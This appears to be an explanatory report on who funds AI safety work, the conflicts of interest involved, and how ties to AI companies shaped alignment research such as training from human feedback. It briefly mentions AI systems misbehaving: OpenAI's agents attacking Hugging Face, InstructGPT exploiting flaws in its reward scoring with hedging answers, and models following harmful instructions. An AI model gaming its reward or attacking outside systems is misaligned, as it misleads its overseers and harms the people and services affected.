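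| Funder | Who is behind it | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | The nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | Nothing | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Rich donors whom it advises | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million |
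| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors in several countries | Not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35 million | $64 million |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the 2025 money on the full list and is expected to supply about 54% in 2026. Both shares are rough because some money appears twice, many of the 2026 figures are plans, and Coefficient Giving's totals include some work on other catastrophic risks.

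The falling share also makes the field look more independent of Moskovitz than it is. He provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. He is also one of the donors to Lightcone Commons, a new scheme that expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. The OpenAI Foundation, the largest new funder, owes its wealth to an AI company, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

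Lightcone Commons's part-time evaluators include Richard Ngo, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz, so some prominent critics of AI companies now help decide where money goes. Coefficient Giving has moved towards quicker decisions by fewer people, and a typical grant now needs approval from one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to start an institute. Quick decisions are useful if advanced AI is close, but having fewer people involved makes a bad choice easier to miss.

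### The offer to Nya Dagbladet

Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. The institute therefore did not need money from Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, and could choose allies without asking it. In 2022 the institute offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, a Swedish news site. The Swedish anti-racist magazine Expo revealed the offer in January 2023 and described the site as far-right.

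Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that the institute had learned of the site's positions during its checks, a few months after making the offer, and had immediately withdrawn the offer. The withdrawal shows that the institute had a limit on acceptable allies, but it had promised money before finding out whether the site was within that limit.

Funders still withdraw money because of what a recipient says. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund cancelled the rest of a recommended grant to the researcher John Wentworth. According to Manifund, the fund called some of his public statements "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The organisation that runs the fund also says it does not want to support calls for violence or work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" debate about AI. The rule about violence is fairly easy to apply, but the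 rule about debate is harder because an accurate advertisement telling workers that a company plans to replace them might well inflame people.

### The rise and collapse of FTX's fund

In 2022 the field briefly seemed to have a second donor on Moskovitz's scale. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His Future Fund opened that February, planning to give away at least $100 million within a year, and by September it had committed about $160 million. His companies also invested $500 million in Anthropic that spring, most of the company's funding round.

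In November FTX ran out of money when customers tried to withdraw their deposits, because Bankman-Fried had used those deposits elsewhere. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Charities that had relied on his promises lost their funding, and the bankruptcy estate tried to recover some grants the fund had already paid. Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center said it would return $1.25 million because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

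Money from FTX's fraud helped pay for Anthropic's growth, but FTX's shares in the company carried no votes, so Bankman-Fried could not use them to run it. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors. The largest buyer, which spent about $500 million, belonged to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund. Anthropic had reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds.

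After FTX collapsed, everyone else in the field depended on Good Ventures again. Moskovitz later wrote that FTX's arrival had felt like the start of a broader group of donors. After the collapse, he became preoccupied with the problem of being almost the only donor.

### Good Ventures leaves several causes

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of causes that received less than 5% of its annual grants, and that by default it would not enter new ones in the near term. It did not publish a list, but people on the effective altruism forum named several, including the welfare of wild animals, insects and farmed shrimp, and research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could matter morally.

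A small share of one donor's giving can be nearly all of a small field's budget. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice. If a field with a $5 million annual budget got $4.5 million of it from Good Ventures, losing that support would cut the field's budget by 90% but save Good Ventures less than 1% of its annual giving.

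Moskovitz explained the decision on the forum. He said that every grant uses up his attention, energy and political influence as well as his money, because he has to answer for it. He also thought that work on digital minds encouraged people to see AI safety as a worry about conscious machines, even though an AI system could cause a catastrophe without being conscious. He wanted other donors to fund such work and take responsibility for it. He has since deleted his account, so his comments appear as anonymous, as Longterm Wiki notes, but other people's replies identify many of them.

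Habryka objected that people trying to control AI systems ought to ask whether those systems have moral value. He also thought a willingness to pursue strange questions had attracted much of the field's talent, as well as donors such as Buterin and Tallinn. By his account, Open Philanthropy had stopped funding all of his organisation's programmes except LessWrong. He thought the policy was closer to a blacklist of certain people than a choice between subjects. Moskovitz did not fully reject this. He had disagreed with the results of too many grants in that circle to trust it by default, and he said he had to draw the line broadly because he could not judge every case himself.

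Moskovitz also accepted, based on Habryka's account of what others felt, that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. Such a concession from the donor himself is unusually good evidence that a donor's preferences can restrict people who have received no instructions.

Good Ventures had loosened its limits by October 2025. It was willing to support work on digital minds again and was considering a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy groups case by case. But a new organisation cannot always wait more than a year for a donor to reconsider.

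### Which political groups Open Philanthropy would fund

For alliances, the most important part of this dispute concerned the American right. Habryka had heard that Open Philanthropy would not fund any policy work that was even slightly right of centre. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI policy grants, answered this and other complaints in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (November 2024). He wrote that almost all the American work Open Philanthropy funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. Because most people in AI policy were personally left of centre, he considered work with conservative audiences especially urgent, and he regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to several donors.

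One reader noticed that Muehlhauser had not said whether Good Ventures was among those donors. He then confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He wrote that the boundaries were fuzzy and much narrower than critics claimed. Good Ventures still paid for work that involved Republicans, including the Horizon fellows.

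Muehlhauser and Habryka disagreed about how much this limit mattered. Muehlhauser said that other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for such groups, and that good proposals were scarcer than money. Habryka answered that founders don't propose work they expect the main donor to reject. Both could be right, because proposals would be scarce if there were few able conservative founders, and also if founders had been discouraged. Another forum member had an AI model search a list of the 2024 grants for any to right-of-centre American think tanks, and it found none. That is weak evidence, since a model can misclassify groups and the money Muehlhauser described came from other donors.

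Habryka also guessed that about 95% of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced came from Good Ventures. Muehlhauser denied this, especially for his own team. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports total giving of over $1 billion in 2025, of which over $200 million, or roughly a fifth, came from other donors. That makes the 95% figure out of date, but dependence on Good Ventures may not have eased in AI policy, because much of the outside money may have gone to global health.

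Muehlhauser also wrote that most of the organisation's AI money had gone to training people and producing basic knowledge, rather than to campaigning for particular measures. He said it had supported hundreds of people who disagreed with it in major ways, including some who did not think AI could cause a global catastrophe. He wrote that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and that his grantees criticised them too rarely.

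None of this settles the separate complaint that one donor's priorities drew people towards one set of dangers. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the German group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that distant risks receive a disproportionate share of resources. They describe a chain in which rights violations weaken democracy, and a weakened democracy cannot coordinate to prevent a catastrophe. Funders who prefer dangers that are easy to model may overlook this chain, which is a good argument for funding a wider range of subjects. Müller and Spielkamp also claim that a focus on long-term risk suits companies because it does not threaten their business, but this is less convincing now that some of the same donors fund campaigns to halt the most advanced AI.

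### Investment and computing power from the Gulf

AI companies need far more money than charities do, and few people can supply it. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would help build a huge data centre in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI described the plan as "rooted in democratic values" and as an alternative to authoritarian AI.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director then leading CSET, objected to treating the United Arab Emirates as a democratic partner. She told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025 that the country bans political parties, holds mass trials of dissidents and persecutes their families. It scores about 18 out of 100 on Freedom House's index of political freedom. Toner said the royal family is not interested in giving its population power, so a deal that gave the Emirates world-class supercomputers would worry anyone who expects computing power to determine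 national power.

Toner also saw the attraction of putting chips in the Gulf. The United States has chips but struggles to supply electricity and building permits, while the Gulf states have plenty of land and energy. She thought there might be few drawbacks if an American company fully controlled the site, as the armed forces control a base abroad, but that the danger would grow as the host government gained ownership of the chips or the right to use them. She rejected the common defence that China would otherwise sell the chips, because China could not make enough of them.

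Anthropic had argued against putting large data centres in the Gulf, but in July 2025 WIRED published an internal memo in which Dario Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the region. Amodei admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it, but he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He thought that the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it.

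Amodei distinguished between owning shares and controlling computers. A purely financial investor would get a return but no data centre, no model weights and no formal say. He recognised that even a purely financial stake could give Gulf governments some soft power, because a company hoping for their money in the next funding round has a reason not to upset them. He also expected accusations of hypocrisy, and answered that a company can consistently want a rule against something and still do it reluctantly when the rule fails and its rivals go ahead.

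That answer is logically sound, but it excuses almost anything a competitor does first. It is also hard to reconcile with *Machines of Loving Grace*, published nine months earlier, in which Amodei wanted democracies to gain a decisive lead over autocracies. Critics could fairly say that Anthropic refused Gulf money only until the company needed it. The distinction between shares and computers still matters, because a shareholder without votes cannot use the company's models to spy on anyone.

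Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, helped lead the February 2026 round that valued the company at $380 billion. Anthropic was worth almost four times as much when it listed in November, so those governments have already made a lot of money, although new shares will have diluted their gains.

### Wealth from Anthropic shares

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026, at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, also gave the safety community a new set of potential donors. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation, into a public benefit fund.

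Most of this money has not arrived. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders' promise is not legally binding. The sums also change quickly. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the same promise at $37.8 billion in March. Even so, if the founders gave away 10% of the pledged money each year and 10% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

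Anthropic has encouraged its staff to give by matching their donations. By October, the cost had grown large enough that Weinberg presented it as a burden on investors in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

New donors could loosen the field's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna. According to *The Flood*, employees of AI companies disagree about nearly everything in AI policy; some want the government to nationalise the companies, while others think frequent public releases are safest. But only a few Washington groups are ready to spend large sums on AI policy, so the money may support only a handful of positions. *The Flood* recommends that future donors say early what they want to fund, so that others have time to build organisations for it.

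The new money would also depend on the industry's success. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that if AI shares fall, so will the money available for examining AI companies. A crash could come just when a company is cutting its own safety staff. This is mostly a future problem, since Coefficient Giving's money has come overwhelmingly from Facebook, but a crash would hurt a charity that hires 100 people relying on Anthropic's share price.

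A further difficulty for supporters of broad human empowerment is that donating $112 billion reduces the founders' wealth but still leaves seven people choosing who receives it. The public will get more say only if those seven let others make some of the choices. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, is openly hostile to effective altruists having so much money, and even very good grants might not change his mind.

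### Documented ties and suspected influence

The field has several well-documented conflicts of interest, in which people have a reason to favour one side, whether or not they act on it. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. He led the development of Anthropic's latest safety policy, which recommends that outside bodies review AI companies' safety claims. The policy requires reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic, but Karnofsky has pointed out that the company's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits likely to do the reviewing.

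Another conflict of interest arose when OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. A researcher from Redwood and two from METR worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Redwood had a grant of about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors were early investors in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Nobody has shown that the grant affected the findings, and METR's involvement provided some protection. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions.

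Other groups set different limits. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, while the Center for AI Safety and Yudkowsky's institute have not published a policy on donations from those companies' staff. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and still expects to distribute about $100 million in 2026. Reporters also face conflicts of interest over funding. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of the publication Transformer, which disclosed this in its article about who might receive Anthropic's wealth.

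The claim that these ties changed particular decisions remains unproven. Holly Elmore has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund PauseAI US because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a forum post, relays her complaint that many effective altruist institutions avoid public campaigns for a pause for fear of losing influence. These motives are plausible, but a funder could also doubt that protests work or fear, as Anton Leicht does, that the founders of a mass movement would lose control of it. Muehlhauser warned that most guesses he had seen about why his organisation refused a grant were wrong.

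Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, defends its role by arguing that governments move too slowly to build safeguards in time and that AI companies should not regulate themselves. "We’re definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Semafor. In 2025 the organisation publicly asked other donors to enter the field and correct its blind spots.

Since October 2026, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have by default donated any stake they acquire in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. This removes a reason to favour those companies, because the profits go to a charity with no role in AI policy.

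The new policy may not cover the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz bought for himself. Longterm Wiki, a reference site compiled by machine, reports that he moved $500 million of them into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025. If that is correct, he gave up the chance to profit personally from those shares. But if the vehicle funds AI safety grants, grantees still benefit when Anthropic's shares gain value.

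### Records that could settle the question

Money can shape a field's opinions in two ways. A donor may choose people who already agree, or people may change their views to get or keep a grant. Either way, the donor ends up with grantees who share its views, so a list of grantees isn't enough to tell the two apart.

A funder's scores for its applicants would help show whether grants change what groups say. Suppose that it funds every group scoring at least 70, and that the groups just above and just below this line had each published about ten criticisms of Anthropic a year before the grants. If the funded groups later published five a year and the rejected groups still published ten, the grants probably changed what the funded groups said. If the funded groups had instead been quieter before the grants, the funder probably selected them for that or for a related trait. A researcher would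 also have to count the rejected groups that closed, because closing would have ended their criticism.

Dated notes from grant meetings could show whether a donor refused to fund a pause campaign or a conservative group that staff at Coefficient Giving had recommended. The notes would not include proposals that staff never made because they expected a refusal, so researchers would also need to interview former staff. To check for conflicts of interest, researchers would need to know when donors and grantmakers held shares in AI companies and who recused themselves from which decisions.

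Little information about this funding is public. Manifund found that Coefficient Giving's grants database omitted its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, and more than $70 million in further support for Redwood, although Coefficient Giving had announced both. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to prepare society for AI, but it had not published a list of recipients by 1 November.

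## What ties to AI companies did to alignment research

AI companies can influence research much as donors do, because they supply salaries, computing power and the newest models. Richard Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did so much to build marketable AI in the name of alignment that the word no longer distinguishes their work from capabilities research. His main example is training from human feedback, which Paul Christiano helped develop at OpenAI.

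### How training from human feedback works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. This teaches it a lot about language but doesn't teach it to do what a user asks. When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3, in French, for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced a list of other story assignments.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a more obedient model called InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

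1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 requests.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 requests. A separate "reward model" learned to give higher scores to the answers people preferred.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

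The reward model learns from pairs of answers. If one answer scores *d* points more than another, the model's predicted probability that a person will prefer it is 1/(1 + e^−*d*). A one-point lead gives a probability of 73%. When a contractor prefers the lower-scoring answer, training adjusts the scores to raise the predicted probability of that choice. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so a few minutes of human work provides a lot of training data.

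A language model can also learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told contractors to reward modesty. To limit such problems, OpenAI penalised the model for drifting too far from the version that had only imitated human answers.

### From alignment projects to products

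Christiano first wrote about this approach in 2015. When he began experiments at OpenAI in 2017, he considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use feedback from real people. Christiano saw the method as groundwork for "scalable oversight", in which AI systems would help people judge work too difficult to check alone. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue and a person decides which is right.

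Those plans needed models that could follow an argument. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed the debate method, recalled that his team at OpenAI struggled to make language models obey instructions and then decided to make the models stronger. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model good enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. He then led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 chips. Alignment was therefore one of OpenAI's reasons for building more powerful models.

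By 2021 OpenAI was also working on WebGPT, which could search the internet. Ngo remembers its leader, John Schulman, presenting it as alignment work because a model that could look things up would be more honest. That attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. Another OpenAI researcher recalls telling everyone involved that this rationale was obviously poor. According to Ngo, much of ChatGPT's code came from WebGPT, and someone who was on the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

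Irving had moved to DeepMind, whose leaders were more interested in agents that learned in games and simulations than in language models. He knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2 but could not say so. He persuaded his colleagues to take language models seriously, and in 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained from human feedback. DeepMind presented Sparrow as alignment research, and Ngo considers it important for Gemini, the company's later commercial model.

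Some safety researchers had argued that language models were a safer route to powerful AI than agents that learn mainly by trial and error. Ngo doubts they were sincere, because researchers at all three companies went on to add reinforcement learning to language models. This is weak evidence, because training from human feedback adds a little reinforcement learning to a model that has learned mostly from human text, and a penalty for drifting from the original model limits how far its behaviour can change. A person could accept this kind of training and still fear an agent that learned entirely by trial and error.

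In its first paper, Anthropic set out to train an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo points out that Anthropic invented this assistant, the predecessor of Claude, to have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer. He also complains that "harmless" often meant inoffensive, which protects a company's brand more than it prevents a catastrophe. But he credits Anthropic with not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, when a company that saw alignment only as product development would have had little reason to wait.

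### What the InstructGPT study measured

The main evidence that this method improved products comes from InstructGPT's developers. They asked raters to compare different models' answers to customers' requests, giving the models no other instructions. Raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Ngo cites this result against Christiano but wrongly describes the larger model as having already learned from human-written answers. The more relevant comparison was between two 175-billion-parameter models that had both learned from such answers. In 73% of cases, raters preferred the one that had also learned from feedback based on the contractors' rankings. That is a big difference, but some of it may have come from the extra human data.

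Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, also pointed out to Ngo that OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please the kind of people who then judged it. Ngo conceded that allowing for this might greatly reduce the hundredfold advantage in size. Ouyang and colleagues had partly checked for this by hiring raters who had produced no training data. Those raters preferred InstructGPT about as often as the others did, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of 40 people. But OpenAI found both groups through the same suppliers, and the requests came from its own customers, so the study doesn't show what the wider public would have preferred.

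InstructGPT was also safer in some ways. On tasks that required using only the information in the request, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it was no less biased and usually followed harmful instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were not directly facing problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

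The reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' needs, spending more on aligning existing models was better value than training larger ones. Commercial reasons alone could justify that conclusion, without any concern about catastrophic risk.

### Whether ChatGPT needed the method

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published eight weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Christiano (2023) defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He thought RLHF was not yet very important commercially and that imitating good human answers worked nearly as well. In the discussion below the post, he wrote that ChatGPT's effect would have been "very similar" if OpenAI had trained it only on good conversations. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because anyone could talk to it directly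 and because few people had noticed how much language models had already improved.

As evidence, Christiano compared two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, the older one learned only from demonstrations, while the newer one, like ChatGPT, used reinforcement learning and a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which the newer model was only modestly better.

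Others thought reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was essential. Goldberg (2023) argued that models like ChatGPT need reinforcement learning, not just demonstrations. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had expected RLHF to be too simple to work, but said after Sparrow that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Ngo also points to Sydney, Microsoft's erratic early chatbot, which he says was not trained this way. Sydney is weaker evidence, because the people discussing it under Christiano's post relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, and one of them thought Microsoft had just trained it badly.

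The InstructGPT study makes it hard to believe that feedback added almost nothing. But it can't show how popular ChatGPT would have been without feedback, because a rater who compares two answers may notice faults that a user who sees only one would forgive. OpenAI could have tested Christiano's claim by giving some randomly chosen users a version trained only on good conversations and counting how many came back.

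Christiano guessed that his work on feedback and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days, and that releasing ChatGPT had brought it closer by one to four weeks. Oliver Habryka thought eight to sixteen weeks was more likely for ChatGPT, partly because the launch had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Neither could measure the effect. Ngo cared more about the reasoning than the number, and found it suspicious that Christiano's post did not originally mention ChatGPT.

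### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that holding back the method could have made AI more dangerous, because when developers neglect an easy improvement, people underestimate what AI can do, and progress is slow until somebody uses the improvement and then abrupt. This is a broader version of the overhang argument that Sam Altman made to Ngo about unused computing power. For the same reason, Christiano preferred a world in which training a transformative AI system cost $10 billion to one in which it cost $1 billion, since companies that were spending less could increase their spending more abruptly later.

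Under this argument, faster progress now does bring dangerous AI sooner. A defender replying to Ngo explained that the supposed benefit comes later, when AI is close to being dangerous. If AI reaches that stage earlier, fewer chips will exist, so the final steps should take longer. Those extra months could be especially valuable because researchers would have nearly dangerous systems to study and governments would have more reason to act.

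Whether this works depends on how the early progress affects the supply of chips. In the invented example below, all three cases start 2023 with the same number of chips.

| | Developers hold back | Developers speed up, and chip supply grows as before | Developers speed up, and success attracts investment in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI nears the dangerous stage | Start of 2029 | Start of 2027 | Start of 2027 |
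| Number of chips doubles every | 12 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| Chips at that stage, compared with 2023 | 64 times as many | 16 times as many | 64 times as many |

In the middle case, the world loses two years but reaches the dangerous stage with a quarter of the chips, which might slow the final steps. In the last case, it loses the two years and gains nothing. Ngo thinks events have been closer to the last case, and cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

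His broader objection is that researchers can always justify speeding up whatever they want to work on by pointing to a shortage of something else. Someone who improves algorithms can assume that a shortage of chips will limit later progress, while someone who attracts investment can assume that a shortage of ideas will. Safety advocates have also worked to get visas for AI researchers, and some have considered starting a European AI project. If each group removes one limit and relies on the others to slow the dangerous stage, no limits may remain.

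Ngo adds that many safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility that AI could rapidly improve its own software without more chips. His critic answered that fewer chips would slow even this process. That is fair, but another commenter noted that the fastest self-improvement now seems likely to coincide with the steepest growth in chip investment, which would be about the worst time for it.

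The overhang argument is logically sound, but like other counterfactual arguments, it is easy to misuse. Its advocates could have made it testable by saying in advance which shortage would slow progress and how quickly they expected it to ease. An advocate who had named chips in 2020 would have had to reconsider when investment surged.

### Where alignment and capabilities overlap

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote the most detailed reply to Ngo from inside a company. He agreed that some of the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect. But he thought progress in alignment would inevitably help companies sell AI, since many of the most visible faults in their products are alignment faults. For example, a model that ignores instructions annoys customers and could be dangerous if it had more power.

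Marks therefore wanted Ngo to weigh the benefits too. He wrote that AI systems could already cause a lot of havoc but mostly don't, and that they write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. He thought that past alignment work and the choice to build AI from language models had probably helped. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of them to luck.

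*Safetywashing* tried to measure the overlap by testing whether models' scores on safety benchmarks rose with their general ability. One of the researchers reported under *What just happened?* that about half the benchmarks were highly correlated with general ability, including those for how well a model satisfies human preferences. A company could improve its results on these benchmarks just by building a more capable model. The improvements may still be real, but such a score is poor evidence of progress in safety beyond what more capable models would bring anyway. The other half of the benchmarks were not highly correlated with general ability, which counts against Ngo's claim that the distinction has lost most of its meaning.

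Marks compared researchers in his position to engineers who make a weapon more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this also makes the army more effective. Ngo liked the comparison and extended it by imagining a group that wanted to prevent the First World War, went to work on precision weapons and attracted a wave of military investment. Each improvement might save lives, but the group would no longer be able to tell its sincere members from those making excuses.

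### Which subjects lost out

Ngo thinks the harder parts of scalable oversight lost the most. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on it at OpenAI, and neither got far. Anthropic instead had AI systems do more of the judging, beginning with Constitutional AI, which replaced much of the human feedback with AI feedback. Marks's team still works on scalable oversight at Anthropic, but Ngo expects most such work to be good enough for training current models and not for supervising much more capable ones.

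Ngo also wants more work on agent foundations, the theory of how any intelligent system forms goals and makes decisions. He does this research himself, so his judgment that it is neglected isn't impartial. One commenter agreed with him that theorists who stay away from companies get little attention, even when their work is excellent. Others replied that in their circle these theorists are highly respected, and that having worked on capabilities at a company damages a person's reputation.

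An earlier study, *Big Picture AI Safety*, gives a different picture. It draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability, governance research and testing models' behaviour from the outside. When asked about the field's mistakes, some mentioned its support for leading AI companies and its history of ignoring policy, but another common answer was that it had relied too much on theoretical argument. These critics would have seen a move away from theory as a correction. The sample was small and did not include anyone from Yudkowsky's institute, which had done much of the theory.

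Interpretability is the clearest exception to the claim that alignment became product development. It became very popular even though it contributed much less directly to chatbots than training from feedback did. Ngo praises Anthropic's early work on it, but company influence may still have made it more fashionable than it deserved. Dan Hendrycks, quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Language researchers at universities also complained that newcomers were rediscovering existing methods.

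Company review can discourage research on some subjects before anyone starts work. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. He said researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish, and that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers. This is one person's account, but it describes how a company can influence alignment research without asking anyone to build a product.

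Some of the 17 experts worried about extreme inequality and people gradually losing power, but the research they favoured mostly concerned how AI models behave rather than who controls them. In 2025, 80,000 Hours could still find only a few dozen people working on power concentration. A company has little reason to pay for research into whether it is becoming too powerful. But universities and independent groups were also slow to take up the subject, so company ties cannot be the whole explanation.

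### Other explanations for the shift

Researchers may have followed the companies because the companies had the capable models. Testing whether feedback makes a chatbot more truthful requires a chatbot that can answer questions. Ouyang and colleagues argued that working on existing systems showed them what worked and what failed, and that alignment research had often lacked this evidence. By 2025, training a leading model took more than 100,000 chips, according to Transformer, and no university could afford that many.

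Researchers may also have chosen problems they thought they could solve. Before 2017, according to Christiano, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. He says they had little interest in more complicated methods that also relied on such training until somebody tried it. Marks adds that simple methods provide a baseline. If debate seemed to improve a model, researchers who had never tried ordinary feedback couldn't tell whether the debate had helped or the improvement came only from the human judgments.

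Even Yudkowsky praised an early paper on learning from feedback, because the researchers had realised that the method would break down if they pushed it too hard, and had measured when it did. Ngo was surprised to learn this, and said it moved him slightly towards thinking the research had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing company teams with independent groups that study equally capable models, including open ones. Suppose that before ChatGPT, 40% of the alignment projects in both settings had a direct use in products. If the share later rose to 70% in both, better models or more tractable problems would be the more likely cause. If it rose to 70% inside companies but only 45% outside, working for a company would probably explain much of the difference.

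Because people choose employers that suit their interests, the comparison should also follow researchers who change jobs. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to return to theory, and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT there, now runs the theory-focused Alignment Research Center that Christiano founded. OpenAI may have offered little opportunity to work on theory, or they may have left because they preferred it.

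Such a count would require companies to share lists of their internal projects, because counting only published papers would miss much of the alignment work that is most useful for products. Marks says he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his team's work makes Anthropic's models more valuable, and to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who want to win the commercial race.
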